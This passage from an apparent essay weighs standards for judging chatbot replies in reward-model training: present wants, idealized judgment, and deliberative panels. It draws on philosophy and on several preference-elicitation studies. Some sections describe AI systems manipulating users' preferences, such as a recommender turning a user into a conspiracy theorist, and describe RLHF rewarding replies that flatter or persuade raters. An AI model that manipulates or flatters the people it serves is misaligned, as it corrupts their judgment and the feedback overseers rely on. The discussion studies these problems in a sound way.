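$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, System 2 keeps her away altogether, and both figures are zero. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

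| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 38 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Very moreish | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 19, but one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other nearly halves it. The platform cannot distinguish them by session length alone. If it keeps raising *p* because sessions keep getting longer, the benefit falls to zero and the user suddenly quits. Engagement and benefit can also rise together for a while before diverging, as in another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, where the more moreish items are also more enjoyable.

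A reward model trained on clicks, return visits or conversation length would have the same problem. A quick rating might have it too, if the rater's first reaction to a flattering reply differs from what she thinks of flattery in general.

This is a strong objection to reading wants from behaviour, but a weaker one to the view that present wants should count. The guest hopes to lose the bowl even while he is eating from it. The host can learn this by asking him, without having to imagine what he would want with perfect information. System 2 in this model is simply the part of the user that looks ahead and knows when it has had enough.

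Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that System 2's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. Infante and colleagues would dispute this as a general rule, though they think two-system models may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. His attempts to quit are evidence of which desire he sides with. Someone who spends a long evening watching videos and feels fine about it has given no such evidence. A platform that treats her enjoyment as a malfunction is paternalistic in the way the second view opposes.

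### When the system changes what people want

Anyone who appeals to present wants must also specify the time, because wants can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Either instruction could count as what she really wants. The problem gets harder when the assistant can influence which instruction she gives.

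In the paper's mathematical model, a person's state of mind determines how they score each action, and the AI's actions can change that state of mind. The main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would now score being shown them at −100, but after his conversion he would score it at +100. The system could be judged by what Bob wants at any of several times, and each choice causes problems.

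Suppose the system scores each moment by what Bob wants then. The first exposure loses 100 points, the second regains them, and from the third onwards the system scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this kind of objective.

If the system instead uses what Bob wanted at the start, it will leave him alone if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one when developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him that way, and pull him back if he begins to lose interest. Retraining may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. Serving someone's original wants can also change him. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his ambition will push him into poetry and keep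 him there even though he is miserable.

A third option is to ask people afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which raters judge a reply after reading it. By then the reply may already have flattered or persuaded them, so training can reward replies for changing raters' minds as well as for meeting their needs.

They compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or makes the system overly cautious. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the action to its doing nothing, so in Bob's case it can only do nothing. Idealized judgment doesn't avoid these problems, because someone still has to choose which version of the person to privilege, and serving that version can push the real person away from it, as with Derek.

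For ordinary chatbot replies, a defender of present wants can reasonably say that what counts is what the person wants at the moment of the request. Developers could ask raters to write down what a good reply should do before they see one, then judge the replies against that. A single reply about train times will hardly change what a person wants from it. This defence is weaker for a system that someone uses for years. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage patterns he might otherwise have come to question.

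### How much correction the view can accept

People who defend present wants as the standard can accept any amount of factual correction. Raters who approve a reply with an invented source usually wanted a true answer, so they made a mistake by their own standard, whether it takes a minute or a year of research to expose it. Defenders of this view can therefore prefer slow judgments to quick ones and use experts, as long as the experts apply the rater's aim rather than their own.

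A standard based on what people want now can discount an impulse that the person already rejects, such as the craving of a drug user who keeps trying to quit, but not one that only the developer dislikes. It can also accept a change in what someone wants if they already hope for that change. Yudkowsky's Fred wants to stop hating people, so an adviser who gives no weight to his hatred is serving a want he has now.

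When a choice depends on irrelevant details, there may be no error to correct. Suppose a rater favours whichever of two poems she reads first. A developer can show her the poems in both orders and record a tie, but this only makes her answers consistent. Infante and colleagues call this "regularisation", and would allow a doctor to do something similar with an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers. The doctor needs consistent preferences to work from, but should not claim to have discovered the patient's true ones.

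Which changes of mind count as corrections depends on how broadly we describe the person's aim. The passenger wants a light thriller because she wants to relax, and she wants to relax because she wants her life to go well. If her aim is a good life, almost any change of mind can count as correcting an error about how to get one, and the second view becomes the first. No correction is possible if her aim is just the literal request, and the same reading would grant Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. The natural place to stop is the purpose she would give if someone asked her what the book was for. Finding that out takes one question, and an auditor can check the answer. But people often have only a vague idea of what they want, and a developer who fills in the rest has to draw on somebody else's values.

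## The case that there is no single idealized judgment

When a rater's aim is vague, different developers could fill it in differently. Sceptics about idealized judgment think the problem goes well beyond vague aims. Working out what a rater would conclude under better conditions requires an idealization procedure, which specifies whose judgment improves, in what respects, in what order and for how long. If equally defensible procedures lead to different conclusions and there is no reason to choose one over the others, the idealized judgment is underdetermined.

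Philosophers found most of these difficulties while arguing about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Choosing between two chatbot replies is a much smaller matter, so some of the difficulties almost disappear, but others remain.

### From desires to informed advisers

On the simplest account, something is good for a person if she desires it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers added conditions to this account. Someone may want a strong drug only because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so they required her to know the facts about what she wants. They later required that she also know the alternatives, understand what she learns, have experienced the options and reason soundly about means and ends. The resulting accounts are called full-information theories.

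The improved person may be very unlike the original. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose fully informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart's wish for a difficult problem has little bearing on what is good for the labourer. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. He would benefit from looking up when it starts, but his fully informed self has no desire to because he already knows.

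Three versions of the theory show how much its details can vary. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) gives authority to the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) makes the informed self an adviser, so that a person's good is what her informed self would want her to want in her actual situation. Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, then lists "which conditions are ideal?" and "who are *we*?" among the questions this raises. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Lewis requires a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

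Suppose a rater has to choose between two recipes. On Brandt's theory, she would go over the facts about each until they stopped changing her preference. On Lewis's, she would imagine each dish exactly as it would taste. On Railton's, an informed version of the user would advise the actual user, who has one saucepan and half an hour. These three methods could easily lead to different choices.

### Can one mind compare all the options?

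Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. He argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first.

Sobel thought the most plausible way around this was an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might grow so used to perfection that she thought her ordinary counterpart better off dead. Her outlook would also keep changing, so there would be a series of advisers rather than one, and they might disagree.

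Murphy (1999) compares Sobel's worry with a familiar complaint about Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose in an imaginary situation. Critics objected that the people in that situation were too detached from the particular circumstances that make choosing possible. Sobel similarly thinks that full information would remove limitations that help shape how we value things.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize to understand how her friends feel when she does this. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what such an adviser wants for her, any more than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of himself would order.

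Rosati's second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, changes what a person is able to appreciate. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

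Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to *full* information. A theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might avoid them. Rosati also argues that people hold ideals about who to become that their present motives don't reflect. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), responds by counting those ideals among the person's motives, so that the person's informed self can take them into account.

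*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a different repair, based on an idea of Bostrom's. It replaces the single adviser who has lived every life with a parliament of versions of the person, each of whom has developed along a different path. They vote and trade with each other until they reach a decision. No member needs amnesia, and disagreement between the versions is no longer a problem. But no member can compare all the lives, someone has to choose the members, and a random selection might produce a majority who had gone mad. One reader of the paper asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

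Another commenter proposed that the adviser could model the lives abstractly instead of living them, so it would have nothing to forget. He found it harder to say how the adviser should use what it learned. A heroin addict thinks heroin is a wonderful idea, but the commenter did not want his idealized self to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He wanted it to judge possible futures by his present values instead. That would avoid the problem mostly by giving up full reflection in favour of what the person cares about now.

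Raters seldom need to live two lives to compare two replies, but they sometimes face a small version of the first-kiss problem. Suppose a rater who knows nothing about compound interest has to decide which of two explanations is better for a beginner. After reading the first, she can no longer read the second as a beginner. A developer who knew what beginners were supposed to learn could give each explanation to a different group of beginners and test what they learned. This would show which explanation was better without anyone comparing the two.

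### What may the adviser recommend?

Railton's adviser is meant to tell the labourer what would suit him, so she needs a way to adjust her own preferences to his situation. Shemmer argues that Railton never supplies one. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, his wish is evidence about John's good but not about his neighbour's. An informed self might have equally selfish wishes for her uninformed counterpart. Requiring her to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

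An instruction to choose "the more helpful reply" has the same defect. Experts who rate replies on behalf of beginners need to know whether to choose what they themselves would enjoy reading, what beginners would enjoy, or what beginners ought to learn, and they can't work this out by learning more about the subject.

Shemmer's repair is to allow only advice that the adviser could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone the person has good reason to trust. If a man is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, his adviser can explain the danger by appealing to his wish to stay alive. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has discovered that she prefers vanilla. Her enjoyment is not a means to anything he already wants. Shemmer thinks we can't reply that he wants pleasure and that vanilla would give him more of it, because a desire-based theory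 of well-being was supposed to explain such notions and can't take them for granted. The repaired theory therefore excludes things that most people would count as good for him, and Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or our intuitions.

A developer doesn't need to define well-being and can assume that people like to enjoy their food. The repair is more useful for reward models than for Shemmer's original purpose. It limits idealized verdicts to ones the real rater could reach, but it also makes them much more like those of the second view, which corrects her factual beliefs without changing her aims.

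### One set of facts, many presentations

J. David Velleman (1988) argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that even an adviser who knows everything could want different things depending on how the facts are presented. "Full information" specifies which facts to include but not how to present them.

Suppose two replies advise a patient about an operation, and one recommends it more strongly. The rater could be told that 90 in 100 patients survive it or, equivalently, that 10 in 100 die. She could also read an account by a survivor or by a widow. If the figures make her prefer one reply and the widow's account makes her prefer the other, presenting the information more vividly won't settle which preference to use, because we would still have to decide which facts to make vivid.

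A developer could show her every presentation, so that nobody gains an advantage by choosing which one she sees. She must still read them in some order and decide how much weight to give each. We can exclude misleading presentations on factual grounds, including a survivor's story that implies that nobody dies, but several honest ones will usually remain.

### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) asked why anyone who thinks that attitudes make things valuable should want to improve the attitudes first. You keep your watch's battery charged so that it shows the right time, and this makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, charging the battery would not make the watch more accurate, since even a stopped watch would be right.

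Full-information theorists generally hold that desires make things good, rather than tracking what is already good. According to Sobel's reply, Enoch considers four reasons these theorists might give for idealizing.

1. Better-informed desires track what is good more reliably. This assumes that something is good independently of desires, which these theorists deny.
2. Idealizing gives more plausible answers about what is good. Enoch objects that many theories could do that, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
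3. People already trust their preferences more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks that this is because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that their preferences can detect independent values.
4. The ordinary idea of value is confused, and idealized desire is a good replacement. Enoch accepts that his argument does not refute this.

Sobel's own answer begins with an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful researcher would have her cleanse her palate between samples, taste each one when equally hungry, and vary the order so that toothpaste did not always spoil the same flavour. The researcher could do this with no idea which flavour ought to win. The precautions do help the taster judge an independent fact, which is what each flavour is like to eat, but her preference can then determine which flavour is best for her.

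In the same way, Sobel argues, informed desires matter because an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, and would not get it by marrying him. Goods we don't yet want are not alien to us either, though Enoch suggests they might be. Most visitors to a town would happily ask a local where to eat, even though the answer might give them a new desire.

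Sobel's reply is convincing for mistakes about what an option is like, such as believing that an invented source exists. But his reason for idealizing supports only as much idealization as an accurate picture requires. Two raters might know exactly what a response contains and how its reader will react, and still disagree about what it should achieve. Sobel says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't deliver an accurate forecast. Loeb (1995) and other critics, including Sobel in 1994, doubted that anyone could provide such a forecast for every possible life.

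Enoch's distinction helps sort the things that raters judge. Giving a rater an afternoon to test a program is like charging a watch, because it can make the rater's judgment more accurate. When the rater is judging a letter of condolence, it is much less clear what the judgment would be more accurate about after an afternoon's thought.

### Carlsmith's three problems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's constitution, had long treated one theory as his best guess about what makes things valuable. On this theory, something is valuable relative to a person because she would have certain attitudes towards it if she went through an idealization procedure. In 2021 he described three problems with the theory, which he called circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

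He first contrasts people with an imaginary robot that makes paper clips. The robot's goal is written in a particular part of its program, so its designers can make it more intelligent and then check that it still has the same goal. People's values aren't written down anywhere. People have a tangle of habits, desires and principles, and the procedure is supposed to produce coherent values from it. We can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because her values are by definition whatever it produces. But brainwashing would also produce values, so we need a way to tell good procedures from bad ones.

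A being with full information would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light but can't explain why in terms he would understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, which his counterpart tells him would be a terrible mistake. The counterpart may have discovered something precious, or it may have become alien to him. A smaller example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this can predict that she would be glad to have read it, and still not know whether to count reading it as education or brainwashing.

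**Indeterminacy** arises if we try to choose a procedure without consulting the person. Giving her full information seems the most neutral choice, but the values she ends up with may depend on the order in which she learns the facts. Full information also doesn't determine how she should weigh one desire against another. Reflective equilibrium leaves open how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Carlsmith sees no reason why the balance that works best in physics, where theories can turn out to be false, should also be right for values if there is no independent truth for them to match.

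We could instead use the procedure that the person herself favours. But she may be torn between several, and her choice may depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. This approach also lets her opinions about procedures override all her other values, and it makes it impossible for her to be wrong about which procedure to use. Carlsmith thinks a person could reasonably reject a procedure after learning that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

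Asking which procedure she would favour once idealized is **circular**, because we would first need a procedure to idealize her. We could look for a procedure that she would approve of after going through it, but far too many procedures would pass this test. Someone brainwashed into loving paper clips might well be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't end the problem either. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years and another ten checked each step, we could still ask for a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking.

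**Passivity** is a problem that arises once someone reaches the idealized state. Imagine a man who believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and who then acquires it. Under his rule, he should now do whatever he would do in exactly this situation. To follow the rule he has to predict his own choice, but he is waiting for that prediction in order to choose, so at some point he has to decide without the rule.

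Carlsmith concludes that people must choose how much authority to give each procedure and each hypothetical self. He still treats idealized selves as advisers. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Carlsmith trusts imaginary versions of himself that see more than he does but remain recognizably human, and trusts them less as they become harder to understand. He also thinks that a large amount of indeterminacy may be tolerable. For example, he can be confident that devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, because hardly any plausible version of him would do it.

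In the discussion that followed, a reader asked whether idealization might be only an interim theory, to be used until someone works out what morality really is. The reader compared it with the rule that we should believe about mathematics whatever our idealized selves would believe, which could have been a decent stopgap when people were more confused about mathematics, though better accounts are now available. Carlsmith had once thought along these lines, because idealizing seemed safe whether or not there are independent moral truths. If there are, idealizing might find them, or at least be our best attempt; if there aren't, the idealized attitudes might be all there is to find. He had since become doubtful, because "carry out your idealization procedure" doesn't describe any one thing a person could do.

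Another reader agreed that idealization fails as a definition of what is good, but considered it a useful rule of thumb for people who are too busy fending off disasters to think carefully. Such people could start by fixing whatever was most obviously wrong with their situation and continue in small steps, approving the next step at each stage. This reader thought that even the first steps would involve value judgments, since removing one obstacle can strengthen some of a person's desires relative to others. A third reader warned against relying on all procedures to eventually lead to the same result. Doing so carries little risk for someone with no firm convictions, but someone who already has them could give up a cause worth fighting for and accept the result of a rather arbitrary process instead.

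### Feedback on a poem

These problems can arise in a single rating. Suppose a sixteen-year-old sends a chatbot her first poem and asks what it thinks. Reply A praises her two best lines and suggests one improvement. Reply B accurately describes eight faults. We have to answer four questions before we can state the idealized verdict.

The result may depend on whose judgment is used, because the rater, the girl and an experienced poetry teacher might disagree even after long thought. At thirty, the girl could be a published poet who is grateful for early criticism, or she could have given up poetry at sixteen because of it.

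The idealized judgment may depend on which facts the rater has. The rater could learn that the girl is easily discouraged, or that she plans to enter a competition tomorrow, neither of which the chatbot knew. Christiano's rule is that an overseer need only know what the AI knows, so under it these facts don't matter. A fully informed rater would consider them, and might reverse the verdict.

The rater's final judgment may depend on the order in which she reads the arguments. Suppose she reads two. The first is for candour, on the grounds that anyone who asks for an opinion is owed an honest one, and that hiding a poem's faults treats the poet as too weak for the truth. The second is for encouragement, because most beginners give up, and the poet will learn more by writing ten more poems than by reading a list of what is wrong with this one.

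If the rater reads the argument for candour first, she may decide that leaving out a serious fault is a kind of dishonesty. The argument for encouragement then looks like an excuse for being dishonest when dishonesty is useful, and she chooses B. If she reads the argument for encouragement first, she may decide that the purpose of feedback on a first attempt is to prompt a second. The argument for candour then seems right for a professional's manuscript but irrelevant to a child's first poem, and she chooses A.

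In both cases she has read the same arguments, believes nothing false, and holds a principle that fits her verdict, so she could reach reflective equilibrium by either route. Experiments on order effects can show how often real people behave like this, but the argument requires only cases where neither route involves a mistake.

Learning how many beginners give up after harsh criticism might weaken the case for encouragement, but it wouldn't show that encouragement is the wrong aim. The rater could reread both arguments, though she might just interpret them again in light of the principle she already holds. In the ice-cream tasting, varying the order helps to establish what each flavour is like without the toothpaste. But there may be no verdict on the poem that the rater would reach without reading the arguments in some order. If so, recording a tie when the two orders lead to different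 verdicts is just one more choice of procedure.

A judge can always read another argument. Someone might point out that the girl could have asked for encouragement and didn't, and someone else might reply that sixteen-year-olds rarely ask for what they need. If the verdict keeps changing, the final judgment depends on when the judge stops.

### If only agreement counts

A defender of idealized judgment can accept all this and still have a usable standard if she counts a verdict as correct only when every reasonable procedure would reach it, and leaves the rest open. Carlsmith notes that people who can't agree on the best voting system can still reject one under which everybody loses. Similarly, most procedures would presumably reject an invented source.

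Suppose three reasonable procedures agree on 84 of 100 pairs, and a reward model picks the agreed reply in 70 of those. On each of the other 16 pairs, two procedures favour one reply and the third favours the other. If the model matches a particular procedure on *d* of the disputed pairs, its accuracy under that procedure is

$$\frac{70+d}{100}, \qquad 0 \le d \le 16$$

which lies between 70 and 86 per cent. It can't be at the bottom of this range under all three procedures, because whichever reply it picks on a disputed pair, at least one of them agrees. Its accuracy averaged over the three must lie between about 75 and 81 per cent.

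Intervals can still be enough to rank two models. A second model that picks the agreed reply in only 50 pairs has an accuracy between 50 and 66 per cent, so the first is better under every procedure. A third model that gets 62 of the agreed pairs right has an accuracy between 62 and 78 per cent. Its range overlaps with the first model's, but one of the two may still be better under every procedure, because each procedure judges both models on the same disputed pairs.

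If the first and third models pick different replies in only 6 of the disputed pairs, the third can gain at most 6 pairs on the first. The first leads by 8 on the agreed pairs, so it wins under every procedure. If they differ on 12, the third would overtake the first under a procedure that favoured the third's choice in at least 11 of them. In general, the ranking is certain when one model's lead on the agreed pairs is larger than the number of disputed pairs on which the two models differ. When the lead is smaller, the better model may depend on the procedure.

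The standard also depends on which procedures count as reasonable. If a developer adds a fourth procedure that disagrees with the other three on 20 of the 84 pairs they agreed on, the number of disputed pairs rises to 36 and the interval widens to 36 percentage points. With enough procedures, hardly any models could be ranked with certainty. Listing reasonable procedures is easier than choosing the single best one, but it still requires a value judgment, and a developer who wants a particular model to win can try to influence the list.

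Dropping the disputed pairs leaves 84, of which the model got 70 right, or 83 per cent. That is a fair summary of how it does where the procedures agree. But the dropped pairs are likely to be those, like the replies to the young poet, where the choice depends on what a reply is for. The reward model will still score those replies, and training will favour whichever kind scores higher.

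## The case for a real procedure in place of a hypothetical one

A developer who trains a reward model on the replies to the young poet needs a verdict on them, even if philosophers never agree on how to idealize a judgment. The fourth view is that actual people should supply this verdict after thinking about the question under published rules. The rules might give five raters an hour with the girl's request and both replies, let them question each other, and then take a majority vote. The resulting slow judgment counts as correct because the raters reached it by that procedure, even if nobody knows what they would have concluded with unlimited time.

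Courts already rely on a real procedure. A jury's verdict has legal force because the jurors heard the evidence and followed the court's rules, and nobody has to show that an ideal jury would have agreed.

Supporters of a real procedure can therefore accept most of what sceptics say about idealized judgment. Several voting systems are defensible, but a country that has adopted one can still hold a valid election. Carlsmith concluded that people must choose which processes to trust, and on this view they make that choice openly and in advance.

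### Preferences that people build as they answer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a person has a finished preference before anyone asks for it. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct it from reasons that involve richer concepts such as honesty, humour or health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. In the poetry case, a rater might find reply B more honest and reply A more encouraging. She may never have had to weigh honesty against encouragement when responding to a beginner's first poem, so she tries to do it when someone asks her, and may find that she can't.

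Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that asking what people would want if they knew more is a partial solution, but it doesn't cover cases where people revise their values, as when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life. They also don't see how to put into practice a target such as what humanity would endorse on reflection.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their alternative on what raters do. A rater in RLHF usually judges whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, and so whether it is good of its kind. She rarely reports what she wants for herself. They conclude that the standard should be a set of norms suited to the system's role and negotiated by the people it affects. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant would not pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, and would let a person's values grow without manipulating them. For a poetry tutor, teenagers,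 parents and teachers might agree that it should be truthful about faults but raise only one or two at a time. Reply A is better under that norm, and applying the norm does not require predicting what the girl will think when she is thirty.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a complete ranking of outcomes. They concede, however, that negotiating everything would be impractical, and that AI systems may sometimes have to follow norms that people *would* agree on. Those norms depend on hypothetical verdicts. Every reward model also relies on such verdicts to some extent, because it predicts verdicts on replies that no panel has seen. But a developer can check the predictions by having the panel judge a sample of those replies.

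### A conversation that becomes a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a small procedure of this kind, in which a language model guides one person at a time through reflection. They share the view that people form preferences by reflecting.

In the first study, participants watched a simple computer game in which four farmers each own an orchard. The main farmer earns points for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. Participants judged whether the main farmer behaved "respectfully", a word they could define for themselves.

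1. The software grouped recorded episodes of the game by similarity and showed the participant a typical one from each group. She explained in a few sentences whether the farmer was respectful.
2. A language model read her explanations, guessed which features she was relying on, and suggested others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives an example. The model guesses that the participant cares about whether the farmer stays in its own orchard, then asks her to consider whether it picks up garbage or steals apples.
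3. She replied to the guess and the suggestions. If her view had changed, she could go back once and explain the first episodes again.
4. The software found an episode that the language model was unsure how to classify, and asked her to explain that one too.

The reward model needs no further training. The language model receives a description of the game, the whole conversation and a new episode written in text characters. It then assigns a probability *p*<sub>1</sub> to the word "respectful" and *p*<sub>0</sub> to "disrespectful". The reward is 1 if *p*<sub>1</sub> is larger and 0 otherwise, and the gap |*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>| measures the model's confidence. Each participant gets a personal reward model based on her explanations of a few episodes.

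After the dialogue, everyone labelled the same 50 episodes, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 of each person's labels. They also built a baseline from the same participants' explanations without the reflective exchange. A second study repeated the procedure with moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and harms someone either way.

| | Respectful farmer | Self-driving car |
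|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Average length of dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Participants who went back to revise | 7 | 1 |
| Accuracy with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy of baseline | 59% | 53% |
| Gain (95% confidence interval) | 9 points (5 to 13) | 12 points (4 to 27) |
| *p*-value | .002 | .05 |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
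| Same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farmer figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful episodes, because one label was much more common than the other. Guessing would therefore score 50 per cent, and the network trained on everyone's labels did no better. Participants meant different things by "respectful". They used 12 features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. A personal reward model is most useful when people differ in this way.

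In the car study, people agreed more. Eight of the nine considered the number of casualties, and eight considered whether anyone was breaking traffic law. Here the simple networks easily beat the dialogue. Participants took about 14 seconds to label a dilemma, so 30 labels would take about seven minutes, less than half as long as the conversation. However, they gave those labels after the dialogue, which may have helped them apply their criteria consistently.

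A study of nine people can show only that the method is promising. With 20 test dilemmas each, a gain of 12 points is two to three more correct predictions per person. If reflection made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one study in twenty. The confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to a very large one and extends much further above 12 than below, which suggests that a few people gained a lot and the rest rather little. Replacing one participant with someone whose gain was 45 points smaller would cut the average by 5 points. All nine came from one university, and none was older than 33. The farmer study makes it more likely that the gain is real, but its participants came from the same university.

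The language models were also weak by current standards. Blair and colleagues name GPT-3.5, and the 2024 version names GPT-4 Turbo for the reflective step. A current model might make better use of the conversation, but it might also make better use of the baseline's explanations, so the gap could widen or narrow.

### Asking which value is wiser

A personal reward model leaves each participant with her own standard, but a public chatbot needs some verdicts that many people can share. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to produce a shared standard with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who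 wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. The median participant took 15 minutes.

An interviewer program based on GPT-4 asked participants what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked about a choice the person had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. One participant began by writing that abortion was murder. When the program asked about her own life, she described being scared in college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. The program condensed each interview into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if the person regards attending to it as part of living well and not just as a means to something else. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

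Participants then compared other people's values. Each read three stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser in some context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realizes that the point was to foster achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can do this better. If most readers agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from discipline to curiosity.

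The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which ranks a value highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. A developer could look up the winning value for a user's situation and ask raters which reply follows it more closely. The researchers left training and testing a model this way for later.

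When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its place was fair. That figure measures acceptance, which is a large part of what the fourth view requires, but people can accept a mistaken result. The researchers also looked for signs that the graph reflects expertise. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, although nobody had labelled those participants as experts. When the researchers counted only direct votes, it fell slightly. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value on one question.

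Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would have an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer to record what people say they care about now and what they recognize as an improvement on it, so that anyone can trace a winning value back to the interviews behind it.

### Finding a preference or installing it

A short dialogue may create the preferences it seems to uncover. In interviews after the farmer study, several participants said that the suggested features had made them reconsider what respect meant. Suppose a participant never thought about garbage until the language model mentioned it, and then labeled 50 episodes with garbage in mind. The reward model based on the full conversation can predict those labels and the baseline can't, so the dialogue would raise measured accuracy even if it had only given her the idea.

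The study can't rule this out, because all participants had the dialogue before labelling, which left no comparison group. The full reward model may also have been more accurate just because it had more information. According to the 2024 version, the baseline used only what participants had written before the reflective step. Under either explanation, accuracy could rise without anyone's judgment having improved.

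The moral graph is open to the same objection, since the researchers had GPT-4 write its stories so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving some readers a story in which the same person moves from curiosity to discipline instead. If most readers approved of the change in either direction, the graph's arrows would mainly reflect how well GPT-4 writes.

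Defenders can reply that quick ratings create preferences too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version. In 17 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content clearly different scores. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of them, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time.

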